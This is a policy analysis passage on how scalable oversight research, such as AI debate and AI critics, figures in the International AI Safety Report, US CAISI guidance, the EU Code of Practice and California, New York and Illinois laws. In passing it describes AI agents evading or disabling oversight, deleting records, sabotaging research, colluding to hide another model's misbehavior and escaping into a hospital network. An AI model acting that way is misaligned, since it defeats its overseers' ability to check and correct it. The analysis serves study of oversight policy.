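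The same part of the Report has two sentences on AI systems without agency, which it describes as potentially trustworthy by design and useful as an extra layer of oversight. These sentences refer to Scientist AI, a proposal from LawZero. The Report lists LawZero among Bengio's affiliations, so readers can see the connection. But the Report gives this proposal from its own chair as many sentences as it gives nine works on AI-assisted evaluation in another section. Scientist AI was at an early stage when the Report appeared, though the text calls such directions only "potentially promising".

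Some of the best evidence on human supervisors is in the section on human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants labeled data with AI help. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably. In a clinical study, doctors were about 6% worse at finding tumors without AI after several months of working with it. The safeguards section mentions the tendency to trust AI output too much, but only as a limitation of keeping a human in the loop.

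The finding is just as relevant to debate. A judge who accepts a mistaken label because correcting it takes effort may also accept a mistaken argument because following the rebuttal takes effort. And if months of AI assistance weaken judges' skills, testing them at the start of a project will overstate how well they do at the end. The Report contains each part of this argument, but in sections more than 30 pages apart, and it doesn't connect them.

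### What two sentences leave out of one experiment

In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues used stronger language models as debaters and weaker ones as judges, in place of people. In debate, two copies of the stronger model argued for different answers. In consultancy, one copy argued for one answer and the judge could ask it questions. In a third condition, the judge answered alone.

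Some questions were about a passage that only the stronger models could see, as in most earlier experiments. Others tested mathematics, programming, logic or reasoning about images, where a judge may see all the material and still not understand it.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the experimenters assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer at random. This is limited support for debate, because consultancy of this kind is easy to beat. Consider a hypothetical judge who answers 70% of two-choice questions correctly without help. She believes a consultant 90% of the time when he is right and 60% of the time when he is wrong. Since he is right half the time, her accuracy with his help is (90% + 40%) / 2, or 65%. If a debate brought her accuracy to 68%, it would be better than consultancy but still worse than no help.

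The comparison with judges who answer alone is therefore more important. Kenton and colleagues found that debate clearly improved on those judges when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not, and that results were otherwise mixed. This matches the pattern in the debate sketch. On some tasks, a company that adopted debate would have gained nothing over asking the weaker model directly.

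Kenton and colleagues also let the debaters and consultants choose which answer to defend, as they would in practice. Judges then accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy. Stronger debaters made the judges more accurate, but the improvement was smaller than in earlier studies. Both results favor debate, but if judges gain little from better debaters, companies cannot count on progress in AI to make debate reliable.

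The Report's two sentences convey the overall finding that methods of this kind help somewhat but not reliably. They omit the condition under which debate helped, the comparison with consultancy, and the fact that the judges were AI models. The last omission is the most problematic because the sentence is about "helping humans", and Kenton and colleagues did not test humans.

Later experiments have not replaced these findings. The small trial by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues favored debate, though by a measure other than accuracy. The work on recursive critique supports a related method. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* still cited Kenton and colleagues as its example of progress, which it described as limited to certain scenarios. It also reported no known research on how human oversight could keep up with the volume of code and experiments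 that automated AI research would produce, a gap that none of these studies fills.

### Whether the summary is fair

The report's summary is fair. The nine works include clear successes, but mostly on short questions with known answers, so calling debate promising without qualification would have misled officials more.

The Report's brief coverage of oversight research is also defensible. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of whether safety benchmarks measure safety, reported that scalable oversight had gained interest among some researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but little attention from the wider AI research community. The Report is supposed to reflect a whole field, from biological weapons to jobs, so its writers could reasonably give a small specialty a few lines. They also had to consider what officials could use. More companies rely on content filters than on debate, so a minister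 asking how today's products are protected needs to know about filters first.

The summary omits the conditions under which debate helped judges. One more sentence could have explained that, in experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and that results were mixed when they lacked this advantage. An official could then ask a company that uses debate which of these situations its tests resemble, instead of only asking whether its method is reliable, which the company can answer by saying that research is continuing.

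Elsewhere in the same section, the International AI Safety Report tells regulators what to look for without recommending policy. It says that removing harmful material from training data seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. On chain-of-thought monitoring, it warns that training a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning can teach it to mislead. The Report's terms would have allowed a similar statement about debate.

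Outsiders cannot easily find out why the passage took this form. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' responses, so readers can follow how a disputed sentence changed. With a similar record for the Report, readers could see whether a reviewer had asked for more on debate, and whether a company had commented on the sentence about what the public does not know. The record would also help address the objection that companies review a text about their own safeguards. The writers can reply that they alone decide what to change, but without a record, readers have to trust their account of how they made those decisions.

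The phrase "not publicly known" may be the most useful part of the passage for policy. Outsiders cannot determine by experiment whether OpenAI or Anthropic uses AI-assisted evaluation to train its leading models, but the companies could simply disclose this.

There is some public evidence of related methods. Li and colleagues mention the use of critics in mathematical training, and McAleese and colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenAI's critics had found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. Outsiders cannot learn from either account how much of a current model's training depends on such checks, or how often the checks fail.

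## What the US center tests and standardizes

The international report relies largely on what companies publish, while CAISI has better access to developers. Developers give it models before release, and its agreements with them cover research and information-sharing as well as tests. CAISI could ask companies how their staff check work they cannot fully follow, but there is no public sign that it has.

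CAISI tests models, writes guidance for evaluators and works on technical standards. Its public descriptions of this work do not mention scalable oversight. The phrase "human oversight" appears in guidance on incidents but refers to a different problem.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. CAISI did not name the earlier partners, but OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the first such agreements in August 2024. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that had not yet been released.

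The center tests models for abilities that matter for national security. When the Commerce Department reorganized the center in 2025, it prioritized cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Developers often supply versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and testers learn more about that ability when the safeguards are removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

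In tests like these, the evaluators can usually tell whether the model succeeded, since an attack program either breaks into the target computer or fails. Scalable oversight deals with work that is hard to judge. To test it, CAISI could plant faults in long technical papers and count how many of them reviewers find, with and without help from an AI system. The center has the models and could recruit reviewers from other agencies, but its announced tasks don't include such a test.

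One of those tasks does come close. CAISI looks for backdoors and other malicious behavior hidden in AI systems. But the department presented this mainly as a defense against technology from foreign adversaries, and did not ask whether American developers can supervise their own models.

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor says in the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that there is no standard way to test how safely AI agents act, even on simple tasks. Earlier methods evaluated only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. An agent that does research is harder to test because the reviewer may be unable to judge the final result either.

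### What the evaluation drafts ask for

CAISI also writes guidance for other evaluators. At the end of January 2026 it released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that software can run and score. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's three parts cover choosing an objective and a benchmark, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary and mainly for technical staff, but CAISI also wants them to help people who buy AI systems. The comment period closed on 31 March, and no final version appears to have come out by December 2026.

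Choosing an objective can be difficult. Suppose a developer wants to show that an AI critic helps its staff find faults in research papers. A benchmark of science questions would measure the critic's knowledge. A benchmark of faulty papers would be better, but it would still measure the critic alone, not how much it helps the staff. The developer could let a weaker model stand in for the staff, as Kenton and colleagues did for people in their debate experiments, but the result would apply only to that model. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, and it asked commenters when other kinds of evaluation are more useful.

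In NIST AI 800-3 (February 2026), CAISI distinguishes a system's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all questions of that kind, and shows how statistical models can help estimate both.

Suppose the developer's critic finds 80 of 100 planted faults. Its detection rate on those faults is 80%, apart from any variation between runs. But the 100 faults are only a sample if the developer wants to know how well the critic would do on similar faults in general. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 88%. If an authority required a rate of 75%, the critic would appear to pass, but its true rate could be too low. With 400 faults and the same score, the interval would shrink to about 76% to 84%, which is entirely above the required rate.

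But a larger sample only helps with faults like the ones the testers planted. If a model sabotages its own research, it may introduce a kind of fault the testers didn't plant. So an evaluator testing oversight would have to justify which kinds of faults to plant as well as how many.

The center's newest draft may be easier to apply to oversight. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened the draft for comment on 24 November. Uplift is the improvement in what people can do when an AI system helps them. Researchers mostly use the term for harmful tasks, such as making a biological weapon, and often measure uplift by comparing people who have the system with people who do not.

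Bowman and colleagues made a similar comparison in their 2022 experiment with an unreliable AI assistant. A developer could do the same with people reviewing work for faults. If the reviewers found 5 of 20 planted faults unaided and 11 with an AI critic, the critic's uplift would be 30 percentage points. Comments on the draft close on 22 February 2027, so oversight researchers still have time to propose reviewing as a task.

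CAISI has also studied how organizations monitor AI systems already in use. In March 2026, NIST (2026) summarized three workshops and a literature review on the subject, listing gaps, open questions, and repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

### "Human oversight" in the incident guidance

In October, CAISI followed with guidance on incidents, written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" because of the September order on terminology. The order gives that term the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in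 existing federal law, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, so the practices apply to agents that companies already run.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, including measures meant "to ensure human oversight". An agent can evade or disable oversight in this sense, for example by switching off a log.

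Scalable oversight deals with the problem that reviewers may have every log and still not know whether the work is sound. An agent that deletes the records of failed experiments has probably caused a control incident. If it hands over all its records but makes an honest mistake on page 70 of a study, there is no incident, even if the reviewer misses the mistake. Deliberate sabotage there would probably count as an incident, but someone would have to notice it before anyone could report it.

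The practices on monitoring are closer to oversight research. As described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, companies should attack their own monitors to find weaknesses and assume that an agent's output might contain an attack on the monitor reading it. In incident investigations, people should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. This makes it less likely that a model will conceal a closely related model's misbehavior, a risk similar to the collusion that Buhl and colleagues worried about in their debate sketch.

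Before restarting an agent, a company should also check that its improved controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did. A company could fail this test, but passing it only shows that the controls recognize a failure the company already knows about, whereas the reviewer of a hundred-page study has to find an unknown one.

Under another practice, a company should recover from incidents during training without reinforcing the bad behavior or making future misconduct harder to detect. UK AISI's researchers gave a similar reason in May for keeping a model's written reasoning out of its training.

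The similarity does not show that CAISI took the idea from them. NIST credits cybersecurity frameworks and the center's own experience testing models, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Within NIST's industry consortium, a group that works on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment gave feedback. An oversight researcher may have taken part, but the named sources do not lead back to an oversight paper.

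The guidance also builds on a NIST workshop in May with more than 400 participants. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they discussed the difficulty of reproducing an incident when a model responds differently each time. They also discussed recording a model's reasoning, because ordinary security tools may not detect a change in its behavior. Such records would be less useful for models that rely on latent reasoning, which isn't written out as text. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) named monitoring and evidence collection as areas for further work, so more detailed guidance may follow.

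### Standards for agents

CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative has three pillars: industry-developed standards and American leadership in international standards bodies; open-source protocols that help agents from different companies work together; and research on agents' security and identity.

None of the pillars addresses how to judge the quality of an agent's work. A standard on identity, for example, could help a company establish which agent changed a file and on whose authority, which would be useful after an incident. But a reviewer who knows which agent wrote a proof still has to decide whether the proof is right.

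Standards bodies usually write down methods that already work, so the omission is understandable. Researchers are still changing the basic protocols for debate, so a standard requiring a particular protocol could soon be out of date. It would make more sense to standardize how companies report tests of their reviewers, including who planted the faults and how many the reviewers missed.

### What the international network agreed

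The American center also founded an international network of institutes in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began as a network of AI safety institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

In February 2026 the members published a list of practices and open questions for automated evaluations. The list came from a December 2025 meeting that CAISI hosted in San Diego, which industry representatives also attended. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the preliminary consensus reflects much of CAISI's own work, including the benchmark draft, so the two documents are not independent. The consensus does not include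 debate as a separate topic, although UK AISI had published its debate sketch nine months earlier.

Agreement on automated evaluation is still useful. If the British and American institutes measure the same ability in different ways, a developer can quote whichever result looks better. Common methods would make that harder and would help oversight researchers compare results across laboratories.

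The members may find it harder to agree on the purpose of the methods. CAISI says its participation should promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and that it will advocate for American interests. Other governments also pursue their own interests in technical bodies, though they usually say so less openly.

### How voluntary guidance can become binding

A voluntary NIST document can become binding when someone with power over an organization requires its use. This often happens through contracts. Many American defense contractors, for example, must follow Special Publication 800-171, NIST's security requirements for sensitive information. The President can also make guidance mandatory for federal agencies. A 2017 executive order required them to use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which began in 2014 as voluntary guidance for critical infrastructure.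 Some US states have also cited NIST documents in statutes.

Guidance can affect a company in court without any of these steps. In the National Law Review, Frances Green and Ann Parks of the law firm Epstein Becker Green predict that the October practices will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. For example, if an agent escaped during training and damaged a hospital's network, the hospital could sue, and the developer could have to explain why it had not followed three federal agencies' recommendation to test its shutdown mechanism.

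Green and Parks also expect the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurers' questionnaires. Lawyers who advise companies have some reason to stress such risks, and Green belongs to a task force of NIST's AI consortium. Their predictions are still plausible, because judges and insurers need a standard of care for AI agents and have few others to use. The agencies describe the practices as voluntary and not as legal guidance.

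By December 2026, no federal contract rule, statute or court decision appears to have made the October practices or the evaluation drafts binding on developers. Contracts look like the most promising route to binding requirements, since participants at the May workshop saw a need for stronger provisions on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. The September order on terminology does not require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

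Oversight researchers would gain little even if the documents became binding. An agency that wrote the benchmark draft into a purchasing contract could make a supplier explain how it chose and ran its tests, but the supplier would not have to test its reviewers unless the agency separately asked for that. The October practices would require more, including evidence that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, but not evidence that anyone can tell good research from bad.

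### A classified test and a voluntary accord

Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, gave the security agencies a major role in testing. As Mingyan Liu describes it in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the order directs national security officials to build a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before they release the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary.

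Liu mainly criticizes the order for letting the director of the NSA both set the standards and decide which models meet them, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also contains no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as the one MITRE runs for national security work, assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for partners. Liu admits that this would take time and money, but thinks it is manageable because the centers already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

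Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding out whether a published experiment influenced the test. Oversight research would probably contribute little to the test anyway, because the order's benchmarks measure what a model can do to computer systems.

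Alignment does appear in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September by President Trump and technology executives, including the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that, under the accord, companies should monitor the capabilities and alignment of their frontier models during training and deployment. They should also maintain internal monitoring teams, pay for independent outside assessments, and set up independent board committees to receive the audit reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

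The accord is voluntary, though the White House calls it "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said it was meant to assure customers and the public that the technology would work as intended. The reported terms do not specify how a company should measure alignment. One auditor might accept staged tests in which the model behaved well, while another might ask how many planted faults the company's reviewers had missed. A company audited either way could report that it had passed an outside assessment.

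By November the administration had not said how it would check whether companies were keeping their promises, AP reported. Developers can also limit what outside evaluators see, or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing has if companies set up their own evaluations and hire their own evaluators. One role for CAISI could be to test the auditors by giving several firms the same model with the same hidden fault and comparing what they find.

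The administration may take further steps after the accord. In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend a federal response on matters including cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how AI companies report breaches, according to TechRadar. Its recommendations should arrive around February 2027, close to the deadline for comments on CAISI's uplift draft.

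### Leadership and publication

CAISI's leadership has been unstable during this period. After the White House removed Collin Burns, Chris Fall became director in April 2026 and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), a Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment had been interim from the start, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the center still had no permanent director.

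By then the center had also stopped publishing its research, AP reported, and members of Congress had been asking since August why it no longer released reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. CAISI still published guidance, releasing the incident practices in October and the uplift draft in November. But a draft on how to test a model does not replace the test results. If CAISI found that a company's monitors had missed serious misconduct, other researchers and regulators would need to know about the finding before they could try to explain the failure or ask the company about it.

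AP contrasted this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets standards. CAISI could not publish everything, because some of its results concern weapons or unreleased products, but it could publish its methods, the number of serious failures and whether the developer fixed them.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also objects to treating model safety mainly as a national security matter. He thinks this approach favors secrecy and neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

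When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganized the center in 2025, he said that national security had long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and he promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In November 2026 the White House said that Trump would ensure that the US continued to lead in AI. Some argue that closer ties to the President could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the center's funding.

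More money would help CAISI test more models, but officials who depend on the White House may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses a company whose chief executive has just signed an accord there. Congress could give the center more protection by establishing it in law. On 25 June the House science committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill does not appear to have become law by December 2026. Even with such a law, test results could remain secret unless Congress required the center to publish them.

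## Where laws and codes draw on the institutes and the report

CAISI's guidance is voluntary, but the European Union and California already impose legal duties on frontier developers, and New York and Illinois will begin to do so in January 2027. Little oversight research appears in the texts of these laws or in the EU's code of practice. Most of their oversight requirements address models that evade their supervisors, and very few address supervisors who cannot follow the work they oversee.

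### The European code and its legal force

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks (large-scale risks that come with those models' capabilities). The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described the code's safety and security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

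Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, which involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than other ways of proving it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence that they do.

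The Commission's enforcement powers make the Code close to binding for companies that have signed it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and tell a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model.

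### What the Code contains on oversight

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* for the Commission. The chapter does not use the terms "scalable oversight", "debate", "weak-to-strong generalization" or "safety case", and it does not mention the International AI Safety Report.

The drafters were free to name specific research, and they did so for security. A company that describes how it protects its models from theft must explain how far its measures align with international standards or other guidance, and the Code gives a RAND report on securing model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as an example. Security researchers can point to that line to show that a particular report affects what companies write to a regulator, but the Code has no similar line for oversight researchers to cite.

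The institutes appear only once, as a group. When companies list the risks their models could pose, they must take into account information from the Commission's AI Office, its scientific panel, or initiatives "such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes" that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. UK AISI belongs to that network, which has since changed its name, so its warnings could reach developers this way if the AI Office endorsed the source first. The provision affects which risks a company considers, not how it supervises its models.

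The Code's main provision on safeguards requires "appropriate" mitigations that can withstand attack. Its eight examples include filtering training data, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse some requests, and releasing it in stages. The last example covers "other emerging safety mitigations", such as ways to make a model's chain of thought transparent or to stop a model from subverting its other safeguards. Debate could count as one of these, because the list is open-ended. But the examples are optional, so the Code doesn't require companies to try debate.

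The list includes techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behavior, although the International AI Safety Report found that mathematical verification had seen little use in production systems. Since the list includes immature methods, immaturity alone cannot explain why it omits debate.

The reporting rules are more relevant to oversight. Before it puts a model on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office a report on it, with up to 15 business days' grace in some cases. The report must describe how the company uses the model, including in the "oversight, and/or evaluation of models", so a developer that uses its current model to check its next model's work must tell the regulator. This is the closest the chapter comes to scalable oversight, but the company does not have to report how often the checking model is wrong.

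Other parts of the same report could reveal that. The company has to justify its view that the risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and describe the limitations of each safeguard. It must also give the AI Office the information it needs to understand important changes in risk, such as a model's chain of thought becoming harder to read. The decrease in monitorability that OpenAI disclosed for GPT-6 Astra is one example.

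A provision on testing safeguards may give oversight research its best chance of being used. If a company's decision to proceed depends on a safeguard, the company must evaluate that safeguard in corresponding depth, with techniques that are at least "state of the art". Samwald and colleagues define the term as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond what companies already accept as best practice.

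Suppose a developer lets AI agents do safety research and tells the AI Office that the risk is acceptable because experienced staff review every paper. That argument depends on what the reviewers catch, so the AI Office could ask how the company tested them. If researchers had published a good way to measure what reviewers miss in long technical work, the company would have to match it or justify a different method. An oversight paper could then change what a developer has to show, even though no rule mentions the paper.

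That reading is untested, and a company has two good arguments against it. The provision is in an appendix on evaluating models, so a company could argue that it does not cover evaluating staff. Most published experiments use short questions with known answers, so the company could also argue that there is no state of the art to match for hundred-page studies.

### Outside evaluators

One of the Code's two duties on outside testing requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk before release. A company may skip this testing if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

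After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any chains of thought. Models similar to safe ones are again exempt. The company may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against them for publishing, provided they follow certain rules. Its disclosure policy can delay publication for at most 30 business days after it learns of the findings, barring exceptional cases.

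An academic group could use this access to measure and publish how many planted faults the company's model finds in technical papers. But evaluators get access only to the model, not to the company's staff, so they could not test whether the staff catch more faults with the model's help.

The AI Act's article on human oversight covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires companies to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and stop them. The article does not apply to general-purpose models as such, and it would mostly not cover a developer's own research agents.

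### California's law and the expert report behind it

California's SB 53 can be traced in part to an expert report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for a policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) delivered it in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Inside Global Tech (2025) says they aimed to provide principles for "evidence-based" legislation. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) found that it codifies elements of the report.

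The opening findings of California's SB 53 credit the expert group with sound principles and later cite its report on the growth of dangerous capabilities (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The findings mention neither the international report nor any institute.

The law applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. One is the risk from using its models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Like the incident guidance from CAISI and the security agencies, this provision addresses models that escape supervision rather than reviewers who miss flaws.

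Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Those summaries could include the reviewers' error rates if a developer chose to measure them. But the law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so researchers would not see the figures.

SB 53 leaves each developer to write its own framework and then requires the developer to follow it. A company that promised to measure how many planted faults its reviewers miss would have to do so, while one that promised only that senior staff review important results would just have to carry out that review. A cautious lawyer will recommend the second kind of promise. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about risk does not help much, because a vague promise can be true.

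California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal document whose incident reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's, which give developers 15 days in most cases. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document breaks California law if it fails to meet the document's standards. CAISI's voluntary guidance on incidents could become binding in this way, but only if it contained reporting rules that strict.

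Starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to revise the law's definitions of a frontier model and its developers in light of scientific literature and accepted standards. New research can therefore affect whom the law covers, but not what they must do about oversight.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stated that this amendment was meant to implement the experts' recommendation on third-party assessments. The enacted law omits the audits and requires only that a developer describe how it approaches the use of third parties. This happened even though the recommendation came from the governor's own panel, and oversight research has had no comparable sponsor in Sacramento.

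Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private organizations to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enroll with a state agency. Bills like these could help oversight research indirectly, because certifiers need to know what to test. Neither bill specified how to determine whether a company's staff can judge its models' work, and in July 2026 California still required no independent audits.

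### Audits in Illinois but not in New York

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York also removed the audit requirement it had first passed in its RAISE Act, after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the same template as California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both require developers to publish a framework, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. New York allows 72 hours for that notice in most cases.

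Illinois kept the audit requirement in its AI safety law, SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and have an annual audit begin a year later. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. For the company with a turnover of €50 billion, the largest first fine would be less than a thousandth of the European maximum.

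Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one Pritzker signed, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The audit report states whether the company has substantially complied, explains material deviations and assesses internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

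These are serious safeguards for a compliance audit, but checking whether a company follows its own framework is a limited test. If the framework promises that two experts will review each study by an AI agent, an auditor can check for two names on each study. Nothing requires the auditor to give those experts a study with a known flaw and see whether they find it. A good auditor might do so anyway when assessing internal controls, because the law calls for audits that follow accepted standards and "best practices". Oversight researchers who want to influence the Illinois audits could start by describing a good test of reviewers before the first audits begin in 2028.

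Illinois is also stricter than California about accepting a federal document in place of its own requirements. The document must include independent audits at least as rigorous as the state's, and CAISI's voluntary guidance does not include such audits.

### The standards that these laws refer to

SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The Illinois bill used the same words, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig lists adopting national, international and industry standards among the duties in the enacted law. New York's version probably has a similar requirement, since Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the core requirements are substantially the same in all three states. The European code allows signatories to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions.

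A published standard on overseeing work that people cannot fully check would therefore fit into all these systems, but none appears to exist. The best-known candidates are ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization, and NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's framework calls on organizations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, which a company can do by recording who approves what. Neither document provides a test of whether the approver can tell sound work from unsound.

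Developers might be able to use the reference to industry consensus sooner. The Frontier Model Forum has already published a brief on keeping chains of thought readable, and a developer could cite it in its framework. But the Forum is the developers' own association. A clause that makes industry practice a legal standard lets the companies set that standard themselves, at least until a public standards body produces something better.

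### Britain has no statute to inform

The UK has the best-known institute but no law on frontier AI. After the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems" and said the legislation would strengthen the institute's role. Its September 2026 update on AI policy listed no such bill, and none appears to have become law by December.

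The institute that published the debate sketch and *Loss of Oversight* has no domestic regulator to use them. It can advise ministers, as its directors did in their letter to Burnham, and hope that foreign authorities read its work. A British law requiring safety cases would change this quickly, since the assessors would need worked examples and the institute has several. But the institute might lose some of its access to models, because companies grant it voluntarily and may share less with a body whose findings could lead to a penalty.

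### Citations, colleagues and common ideas

A law can owe something to a research body in different ways, and the evidence for each differs in strength.

Citations are the easiest form of influence to check. SB 53 cites the California expert report, and the European Code cites RAND and the network of institutes. The International AI Safety Report appears less directly, in a template that companies may use to comply. METR wrote the template for the safety frameworks that the Code requires, and one sentence in it says that the company's practices "draw inspiration" from documents including the Report. The template's example language is optional, and a developer that copied this sentence would cite the Report to a regulator without having to do anything the Report describes. METR (2025) later extended the template to cover SB 53, so the same document can be used in Europe and California.

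At least two of the three chairs for the Code's safety chapter also worked on the Report. Bengio chaired the working group on technical safeguards while also chairing the Report, whose first full edition came out midway through the Code's drafting. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who chaired the group on governance, was a senior adviser to that edition. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs call themselves independent experts whom the Commission appointed nine months earlier.

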